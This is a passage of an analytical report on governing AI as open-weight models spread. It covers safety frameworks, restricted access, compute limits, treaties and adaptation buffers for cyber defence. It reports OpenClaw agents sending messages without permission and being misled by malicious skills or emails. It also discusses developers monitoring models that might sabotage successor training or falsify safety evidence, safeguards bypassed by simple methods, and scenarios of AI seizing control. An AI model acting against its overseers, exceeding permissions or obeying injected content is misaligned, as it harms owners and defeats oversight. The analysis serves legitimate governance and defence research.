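That position has some basis, since models also refuse harmless requests, and people who test computer security need answers that would be dangerous if others had them. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and judged that the rest could serve either good or bad purposes. A code of conduct that required hobbyists to keep every safeguard would therefore lose the support of many who mean no harm. A narrower rule against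 helping people injure or defraud others might get wider support, but nobody could check whether hobbyists followed it at home.

### What happened when hobbyists ran AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program in which a model takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, as well as answering questions. In early 2026 many people began running OpenClaw, a free agent that works as a personal assistant. Owners could give it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram, and it could run programs on their computers (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

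Owners could extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills. Anyone with a GitHub account could publish one on its sharing site, according to *VeriGrey* (2026), and the second most downloaded skill let an agent find and install others by itself. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report by the security company Trend Micro on malicious skills that spread a data-stealing program for Macs.

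*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied the security concerns that owners and developers reported. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026, along with 358 reports labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's code repository. Two AI models picked out likely Reddit posts, then people checked everything by hand and kept 162 posts and 180 repository reports that described a definite security concern.

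The posts show how much access some owners had given their agents. One owner had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and said it then sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another found that an agent had got stuck repeating a task overnight, using about two million tokens in six hours. A third person warned that the software kept "logins, bank tokens, and keys in basic text files". Another post said that more than 900 badly configured installations were leaking keys or chats online.

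Akhond and colleagues identified 521 weaknesses in the reports. About 35 per cent involved access, such as an agent that strangers could reach or that could do more than its owner intended. Another 18 per cent exposed private information, and 17 per cent involved outside material that could mislead the agent, such as an email. The researchers did not confirm that each weakness was real. The counts also don't show how often agents went wrong, because people whose agents work well have less reason to write about security.

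Other users and OpenClaw's developers did most of the correcting. By the time of the study, 137 of the 180 repository reports were closed, though closing a report doesn't always mean the problem was fixed. In one fix, developers added a screen where owners could see what the agent was about to do and approve it first. On Reddit, Akhond and colleagues found 543 safety suggestions in 315 comments. The most common, at 27 per cent, was to give the agent as little access as possible, and 17 per cent were about isolating it from the rest of the computer. One person told others to write their own skills and not to "trust anything on that store".

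This advice was much more specific than "adopt safe practices", and it appeared within months, without a congress or a committee. Nobody knows how many owners followed it, but it is the best evidence that AI hobbyists can develop safety norms.

Owners had a strong reason to care because they could lose their own passwords, money and private messages, just as a careless biologist risks their own health. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate has no such reason, because the classmate suffers the harm. Civitai's users organised to save the models when the harm fell on other people. Self-interest is a likely explanation for the difference, but this comparison can't prove it, because the two groups may have contained quite different people.

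Hugging Face's technical checks also protect the person downloading a model. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online-safety regulator, says a partner company scans models for malicious code and users can see the results before downloading. Such a scan helps protect a hobbyist's computer, but it doesn't show whom the hobbyist might harm with the model.

### Whom would the authorities call?

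The FBI could get to know DIY biologists by visiting a few dozen labs and meeting their directors. With AI, officials have mostly approached the hosting companies. Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviewed apps and how many it had removed. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator.

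This is a sensible way to deal with a website that breaks its own rules, but it doesn't give hobbyists someone to call when a stranger on a forum says something alarming. No government seems to have offered people who run AI models at home anything like the FBI's conferences. An agency that wanted to do so could start with the moderators of large forums and the developers of popular free software, who are probably the closest thing AI hobbyists have to lab directors. They would know much less about their members than lab directors do, since they may never have met them or learned their real names.

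### Can companies do the job of a community lab?

Arguably, hosting sites now play the role of the community lab, and payment companies and cloud services act as suppliers. Most people use whatever is easy to find, and a few websites determine what that is. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos came disproportionately from a small number of models, whose variants spread largely through a few sites. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies of models without safeguards, which fit on ordinary computers. Removing a few accounts could therefore make these copies noticeably harder to get.

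Cloud companies can likewise cut off people who rent servers to run the largest models. Many home agents also depend on a model that a company provides over the internet, and that company can close the user's account even though the agent's software runs on a home computer.

The opposing argument is that all these controls stop working once someone has a private copy. One of the three accounts and its 936 compressed copies have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that versions of the models still exist elsewhere. About 41 per cent of the models in the 10a Labs study had between three and eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop or a gaming graphics card without a cloud service. If someone uses one of these models for harm, the victim may be the first to notice.

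Which argument matters more depends on the harm. Many casual users cause most of the damage from fake nudes, so a website that makes the tools hard to find can protect a lot of people even if determined users keep their copies. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone. If one determined person could cause harm on a very large scale, even an excellent hosting policy would not stop the most worrying people.

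The two most likely reasons for DIY biology's good record, limited skill and small numbers, are the ones that transfer least. Some of its practical measures could still help:

- Hosting sites could review risky projects before publication, as BioCurious does, and give owners a chance to fix problems before banning them.
- Volunteers could turn the scattered advice about agents into a handbook, and experts could answer questions if somebody paid for their insurance.
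- Owners could report near misses confidentially, which DIY biologists never had a system for. An agent can keep a record of every action it takes, so a useful report would be easier to write than one about a spill in a home lab.

These measures would mainly help people who want to be careful. They would do little to stop someone who has a private copy of a model and wants to hurt others, because that person wouldn't submit a project for review, ask for advice or report a near miss.

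## Which plans for keeping AI under control assume that only a few developers matter?

Because hobbyists' own rules can't stop a determined person, most plans for keeping AI under control target the companies that train the models. These companies are few, and governments know where they are. The main plans are developers' own safety frameworks, restricted access to the strongest models, controls on computing power, international limits or a halt, and a developer's oversight of its own models. All of them work best when only a few developers matter, but the spread of capable models weakens some much more than others.

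### What the number of actors does to the risk

If each of N independent actors has a chance p of making a grave error, the formula used earlier for people with a dangerous model, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the chance of at least one. With p at 1 per cent:

| Number of actors | Chance of at least one grave error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Limiting the number of developers delays the danger but doesn't remove it. If the 1 per cent risk applies to each developer every year, five developers working for ten years create the same total risk as 50 developers working for one year.

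The formula gives everyone the same p, which is unlikely to be accurate. Most of the 500 would have weaker models than the leaders, and so less opportunity to make a grave error. If five leaders have a 1 per cent chance each and the other 495 have a 0.01 per cent chance each, the overall chance is under 10 per cent. But a few reckless actors can matter more than everyone else. If ten of the 495 have a 20 per cent chance each and the other 485 have none, the overall chance is about 90 per cent.

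The errors are probably not independent either. Developers copy one another's methods, and many hobbyists download the same model, so they may share a flaw. In the extreme case, either all 500 make the error or nobody does, and the chance of at least one error stays at 1 per cent. The average number of errors is still five, but they come 500 at a time. An error can also make later ones less likely, since a public disaster would probably frighten other developers into taking more care.

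### One optimist is enough

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can alone take a step that affects everyone, and each member judges separately whether it would do good. Even if nobody is careless or malicious, the most optimistic member acts, and that person is often the one who has made the largest mistake.

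In an invented example, publishing a certain model would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each developer's estimate of that value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so each has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 58 per cent with five developers and 97 per cent with 20.

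Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement, for example by taking a vote. If the five developers publish only when a majority is in favour, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. The scientists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 did something similar, but they were colleagues. An AI developer that wants to publish may lose money by deferring to its rivals.

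By the same arithmetic, if publishing the model would do good, having more independent developers makes it more likely that one of them will publish it despite the others' mistaken fears. The curse is therefore an argument against having many independent developers only where wrongly releasing a model would do much more harm than wrongly withholding it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which abilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards it will have ready for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which make some of the best downloadable models, are not on the list.

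Each framework covers one company, so how well it protects everyone else depends on what other companies do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all acknowledge this in their frameworks.

The most direct clause is in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, but a year later OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

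Google reasons in a similar way about misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company may release a model with dangerous abilities if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, taking into account what other public models can do. Google reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, one more adds little risk. But it doesn't list rivals' models as a consideration when releasing a model that could greatly speed up AI research or might act against its overseers. That difference makes sense, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the least guarded model available, while rivals' weak safeguards don't make Google's own model less likely to act against Google.

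Anthropic used to promise that it would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities advanced faster than safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace of development.

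In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now separates what it will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. The most demanding ones concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
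- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their level of safety or delay until it can.

The first commitment applies less often as the lag shortens. If a competitor is two or three months behind, Anthropic could soon lose any significant lead. If that competitor also has weak safeguards, the second commitment doesn't apply either. For other circumstances, the company makes the much weaker promise that it would still strongly consider pausing.

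*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), records an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguard. The clauses are reasonable for each company on its own, but together they let the least careful capable developer, such as a company that publishes a strong model with few safeguards, influence the standard for everyone else. Each unguarded release also makes the next one easier to justify, because the extra risk looks smaller every time.

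### Keeping the strongest models for selected users

The best-known example of restricted access is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 50 partners in April 2026 so they could look for weaknesses in their own software. Willison (2026) supported the decision the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

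In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They came from more than 15 countries, and many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need them.

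The plan assumes that every developer with an equally strong model also holds it back. Anthropic didn't expect this to last, and predicted in the same announcement that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months later. According to Fasano and colleagues, it already had the same kind of hacking skill, though Barry estimates that it is weaker.

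Anthropic has since refined the method. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the model of that name, while the public can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Security teams can apply for abilities that ordinary customers don't get.

Earlier in 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval. No government could suspend and selectively restore access in this way if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

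Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, but it stops keeping the model's abilities from attackers once someone publishes comparable weights. The developer can give defenders another head start with each stronger model, as long as it stays ahead.

### Limits on computing power

Chips are physical objects, unlike model files, which nobody can recall once they are published. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data, training methods or finished models. Large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, officials can measure how much computing power a developer has, and only a few companies can make advanced chips. The paper discusses measures such as an international register of chips and a duty on cloud companies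 to report large training runs.

Such rules often need a *compute threshold*, a number of calculations above which a developer must report a training run or ask permission for it. This assumes that dangerous abilities take so much computing power that only a few organisations can train a model with them. That is still true of the leading general-purpose models.

The threshold has to move, however. When the US government limited exports of fast computers, it kept raising the limit because ordinary products kept reaching it. An AI threshold has to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations each year. Home computers also get faster, which further narrows the gap between them and the threshold. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as methods improve. That would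 work only until the limit reached computers that ordinary people own. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly because monitoring it would threaten privacy.

Some specialised models already take little computing power to train. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an early version of AlphaFold, the protein-prediction tool, took about a thousandth as many calculations as training GPT-3. They warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons. A computing threshold set for chatbots would not cover such tools.

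Published weights are a larger problem, because a threshold can cover the company that trains the model but not anyone who later gets a copy.

Controls on chips remain useful after a model is released because they limit how many copies a person can run. A hobbyist with one gaming card can run one small model, while someone who wants thousands of copies of a large one needs a data centre or a big account with a cloud company. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and develop ways to quickly shut down harmful models. This would make mass fraud or a very large hacking campaign harder, but it wouldn't prevent harm that requires only one good answer from a model.

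### A treaty to stop training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants governments to prevent anyone from building a *superintelligence*, an AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Its staff think that such a system, if built with anything like present methods, would probably escape human control and could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China:

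- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free of controls.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.
- Member countries ban research that would make general-purpose models more capable.
- People can go on using existing models.

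The first limit is strict enough that no company could legally train the equal of DeepSeek R1 by the same method, since R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. The second limit supports the first by slowing down anyone who cheats with a small hidden cluster. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 chips reach 10²² in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues think so many countries must take part because developers elsewhere would otherwise catch up. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate the next developer would take a couple of years. The six-month estimate fits the lags that researchers have since measured for open-weight models, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

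The ban on research is the treaty's most controversial part, and the treaty would fail without it. On past trends, the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would then take 16 chips in about six years and one chip in a little over eight, even if chips got no better. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years' progress at once. They think enforcing the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so investigators could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

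A halt to training would not retrieve models that people already have. Scher and colleagues stress that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because otherwise they would also have to control how people run models, which is much more invasive. Since they wrote, Moonshot has published Kimi K3 and Z.ai has released GLM-5.3. If either model is already capable of catastrophic harm, the treaty would come too late to prevent its misuse, though it could still stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

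The treaty would limit the spread of new models better than it first appears. Millions of people can hold a model's weights, but hobbyists depend on a few companies to produce new models. Nearly all the leading companies are in China or the United States, so those two governments could cut off most of the supply. Whether they would want to is harder to say. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

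### Deterrence for states and denial for everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies less on trust between governments. It argues that a state trying to build a superintelligence for itself already has to expect sabotage, because its rivals would fear both its success and its loss of control over the system. Rivals could corrupt the training data, attack the cooling systems or, in the worst case, bomb the data centre. The paper calls this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

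This kind of deterrence works only on a small number of states that have large, visible projects and something to lose. It also needs leaders who can read a threat correctly, since a state that mistakes a harmless data centre for a superintelligence project could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect deterrence to stop terrorists or small hostile states. For those they propose *nonproliferation*, which means denying people access to dangerous capabilities, as governments do with enriched uranium. It has three parts, and published weights affect each of them differently:

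| Measure | How it works | What published weights do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Governments license and track advanced chips, inspect data centres and catch smugglers | It still limits large-scale training and use, but not a small model on a home computer |
| Information security | Developers protect weights and research secrets from thieves | Nobody needs to steal what anyone can download |
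| AI security | Developers build in safeguards and detect malicious users | People can remove the safeguards from their own copies, and the developer can't see what they do |

The deterrence part of the plan is less vulnerable to the spread of capabilities. A hobbyist with last year's model doesn't threaten the balance between great powers, and an attempt to build a superintelligence would, for now, need a data centre that satellites can see. Hendrycks and colleagues add that if training later became less centralised, future AI inspectors might help, because they could check a project without revealing its secrets.

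### Watching one's own models

A developer can also watch its own models for signs that they are working against it. The main worry is that a model doing much of a company's research could sabotage the training of its successor or falsify the evidence that the successor is safe. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by its staff and its AI systems. It also publishes reports on the risks from its models and plans to have outside experts review the reports on the most capable ones.

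Of all the plans, having each company oversee its own AI systems relies least on there being few developers. If a company's oversight works, its systems stay under control whether it has five rivals or 500. The company runs those systems on its own computers, so publishing an older model doesn't make the newest one harder to watch.

Competition still matters, because oversight requires staff and computing power and sometimes delays work. A developer whose closest rival is three months behind will find it harder to pause for two months over an ambiguous warning than one with a three-year lead. Good oversight by the leading developers also does nothing to control copies of other models outside their data centres. The specialists who studied a model don't oversee its downloaded copies, and the people who download it probably won't hire their own.

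### Dangers that depend on who is ahead

The kind of danger determines whether these plans still work once capable models spread. A *fixed* danger begins when a system reaches a certain level of ability, however strong everyone else's systems are. A *relative* danger exists only while a system is stronger than the systems defending against it.

Biological weapons come closest to a fixed danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very capable protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. Hacking is more of a relative danger, since defenders with better models can find and repair flaws before attackers discover them. But the same hacking skill can be a fixed danger to a hospital that never installs the repairs. The lag therefore matters most for fixed dangers, and the capability gap matters most for relative ones.

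The distinction also applies to an AI that acts against its overseers. A modest system could do serious damage if nobody was watching it, for instance by deleting a company's records. But to take lasting control away from humanity, a system would have to overcome both people and the other AI systems working for them, so it would probably have to be among the strongest in existence.

| Plan | Fixed danger | Relative danger |
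|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Misuse: little help once a comparable model is free to download. Loss of control: protect the developer's own systems | Misuse: help if the leaders stay well ahead. Loss of control: cover most of the systems strong enough to matter |
| Restricted access | Misuse and loss of control: delay the danger by about the length of the lag | Misuse: works while defenders keep getting better models first. Loss of control: limits where the strongest system runs |
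| Compute and chip controls | Misuse and loss of control: can delay new models, but can't recall small ones already released | Misuse: keep very large campaigns out of most attackers' reach. Loss of control: strong, since the leading systems need the most chips |
| International limits or a halt | Misuse and loss of control: must start before anyone trains the dangerous model | Misuse: roughly preserve the defenders' existing lead. Loss of control: strongest of all, if every major developer complies |
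| Oversight of one's own models | Misuse: almost none. Loss of control: protects the developer's own systems only | Misuse: keeps the defenders' models trustworthy. Loss of control: very useful, because the strongest systems are the ones under watch |

The spread of frontier capabilities therefore most weakens plans to prevent misuse that becomes possible once AI reaches a fixed level of ability. It least weakens plans to stop a very powerful AI from seizing control, because few organisations can build one. People who argue that open-weight models have made control impossible are often thinking of misuse, while those who argue that only the leading companies matter are often thinking of an AI seizing control.

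The argument from relative danger relies on using the strongest models for defence, but those might be the systems that nobody can control. Pilz and colleagues note that models which are hard to control are also hard to use for defence. They add that the gap between leading developers and others could narrow if the leaders slowed down for safety and the others didn't. A society that relies on the leaders' models for protection also depends on the leaders overseeing those models effectively.

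### Losing control of a model that everyone has

A developer can switch off every copy of a closed model that starts to misbehave, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, so each owner has to notice the problem and act on it. Robert Morris could not recall the worm he released in 1988 either, and the owners of thousands of computers had to remove it themselves.

Many copies of one model are likely to share its flaws, so the formula for independent actors is a poor way to estimate their risk. Suppose a popular downloadable model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it work against its owners in some unusual situation. That chance is the same whether 500 or 500,000 people run the model. But if the flaw exists, the situation that triggers it could arise in a huge number of homes on the same day. Wide release also gives outsiders more opportunity to find the flaw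 first.

Nothing on that scale seems to have happened, which fits what Tse and colleagues found. The problems OpenClaw's owners reported were small, and the owners could switch their agents off.

All oversight assumes that the overseer wants to stay in control, but with enough owners, someone will not want to. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an early AI agent, which they named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for information on weapons, posted some messages on Twitter and achieved nothing. A far more capable agent with the same instructions would be both misuse and loss of control. The developer having trained it not to disobey would not help, because it would be doing what its owner had asked.

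A hobbyist's agent would still be at a disadvantage. It would usually have one computer or a small cloud account, and if the lag persisted, the defenders would have models several months more advanced. That should be reassuring if the danger depends on how the agent's capabilities compare with the defenders', but if the agent could do irreversible harm on its own, their better models might not stop it in time.

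Pilz and colleagues consider a longer-term scenario in which the leading developers correctly judge that a certain kind of model is uncontrollable, and none of them deploys it. Falling training costs would still let more organisations build one, so the chance that somebody eventually does so would keep rising. They think a joint pause by the leaders would probably work only while few organisations had access to the dangerous capability. A longer pause would need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and even that might not be enough.

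### Stop the spread or prepare for it?

The case for concentrating on a few developers is strongest when a danger is new. Large developers usually reach new capabilities first, since the improvements that let others catch up also push the leaders forward. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those developers covers the most severe risks, "at least for a time". A government can require tests from five companies much more easily than from 500, and the results can help everyone else prepare.

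Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nonproliferation is close to impossible to enforce, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think it does harm, because concentrating AI in a few companies gives those companies great power and leaves society fragile if one of them fails. They prefer *resilience*, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever has the models. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person, a closed model or a downloaded one wrote it. Safeguards in the model itself often can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one.

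Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) contains the strongest reply. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never putting them back. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might let small groups destroy civilisation easily. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. If millions of people could make one, a tiny fraction wanting to would be enough for catastrophe, and a defence like an email filter would not help. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that such a technology exists. He also admits that the remedies he considers, including extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance, carry grave dangers.

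These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because spread can be both unstoppable and ruinous, and even a delay of months can be worth having. The main disagreement is about how many serious dangers are fixed ones with no adequate defence. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will produce at least one such danger, and that even defences that eventually work may arrive after the first attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new technology to spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The biology trial with 153 beginners gives some support to their view, but it can't show what models newer than those of mid-2025 will do.

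The two sides also disagree about whether a halt would prevent tyranny or make it easier. Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made, so they see a halt as protection against tyranny. Their critics can answer that tracking chips, restricting research and questioning scientists would give governments powers a tyrant would want. Both fears are plausible, and neither side can measure the risk it is accepting.

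Even strict nonproliferation does not extend to computers in private homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so. If dangerous models come to run on those computers, governments will have to depend on protections that work however many copies exist, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

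## Is a lead of some months long enough to prepare defences?

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits the time available to build protections that work however many copies of a model exist. For hacking skills, that lag was roughly four to seven months in 2026. A well-equipped software maker could fix hundreds of flaws in that time, but many organisations take longer to install the fixes, and vaccines take even longer.

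### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She accepts that criminals and terrorists would try to misuse a capable enough model, but doubts that governments could keep any fixed level of ability from them for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

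Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. A warning that comes three months sooner helps as much as a three-month delay if people act on it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what defenders could do with the time. By *adaptation* they mean reducing the harm a capability does without changing who has it. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff:

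- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company could make its employees' names and addresses difficult to find.
- *Defence* stops the attempt from succeeding. The company could train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open sensitive files.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. The company could keep some false documents among the real ones, so that anyone who buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

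Remedies for an attack on a power grid include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair, which help regardless of which model the attacker used. Some adaptation happens without planning, as when pedestrians became more careful, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that speed limits and safety campaigns also helped reduce pedestrian deaths.

### Does defence take less time than the lag?

The plan works if defence takes less time than the lag. Suppose defenders get a new model s months after its release, need f months to find and fix a flaw with it, and need another i months to install the fix. If the lag is L months, the condition is:

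s + f + i < L

AISI put L at four to seven months for hacking, and Barry put it at six to seven. The best-known measurements of i come from a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. In 2024, Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days, or 1.8 months, to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using. About 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year.

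If defenders get the model immediately, so that s is zero, this is how much time they have left once half the repairs are done:

| Time to find and fix the flaw | Half the repairs done after | Time left with a 4-month lag | Time left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.8 months | 1.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 3 months | 4.8 months | −0.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 6 months | 7.8 months | −3.8 months | −0.8 months |

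A negative figure means that attackers get a comparable model before half the repairs are done. If defenders wait two months for access, every figure falls by two. The plan fails in every row for the slowest 8 per cent of repairs, which take more than a year.

Organisations probably fix most flaws more slowly than these figures indicate, because they have more reason to hurry when attackers are already using a flaw. Products that update themselves, such as web browsers, are fixed faster than the figures indicate.

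### What defenders did with their head start

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly severe. That was almost a fifth as many highly severe flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack on which GLM-5.2 later stalled, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

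Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and the developers' better methods of directing them and filtering the results. A company without people who can direct the models and filter their results would probably gain much less from early access.

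The defenders in Anthropic's programme together found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, Fasano and colleagues report. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone has written a fix and they have installed it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates, The Record reported.

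By November, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The developers of Linux, an operating system used on many servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

The first 50 or so of Anthropic's partners had about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and the 150 that joined in June had about two. Everyone else had to wait for the fixes. If a partner joined two months after the April launch and took one month to fix a flaw, then at the speed Verizon measured, half the repairs at affected organisations would have been finished by the end of August, a few days after Z.ai published the model's weights.

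### Have open-weight models matched those of April?

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August, so that it could test and strengthen the safeguards. It also gave selected security partners controlled access, which gave a few defenders a very short head start.

Fasano and colleagues, who judged that GLM-5.3 had the same kind of skill as Mythos Preview, also tested those safeguards. In their simulations, simple methods got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Tests by the security firm Irregular suggested that the model's abilities were more limited. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was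 Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better.

If GLM-5.3 is a less reliable version of Mythos Preview, defenders had four to five months to prepare for attackers who need only one success in many attempts. They have longer to prepare for attackers who need a model that succeeds consistently. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5, the other model behind April's jump.

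Closed models have since improved again. On 1 December AISI reported that, in every completed run, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated company network with much stronger security. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test. The network was small and undefended, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is still a warning that a new period for preparing defences has begun. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models could do the same between about April and July 2027. Counting from the models' release instead of AISI's report would make those dates earlier.

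### When a fix helps attackers

A published fix can show attackers where a flaw is. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and this delay is called the *patch gap*. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes.

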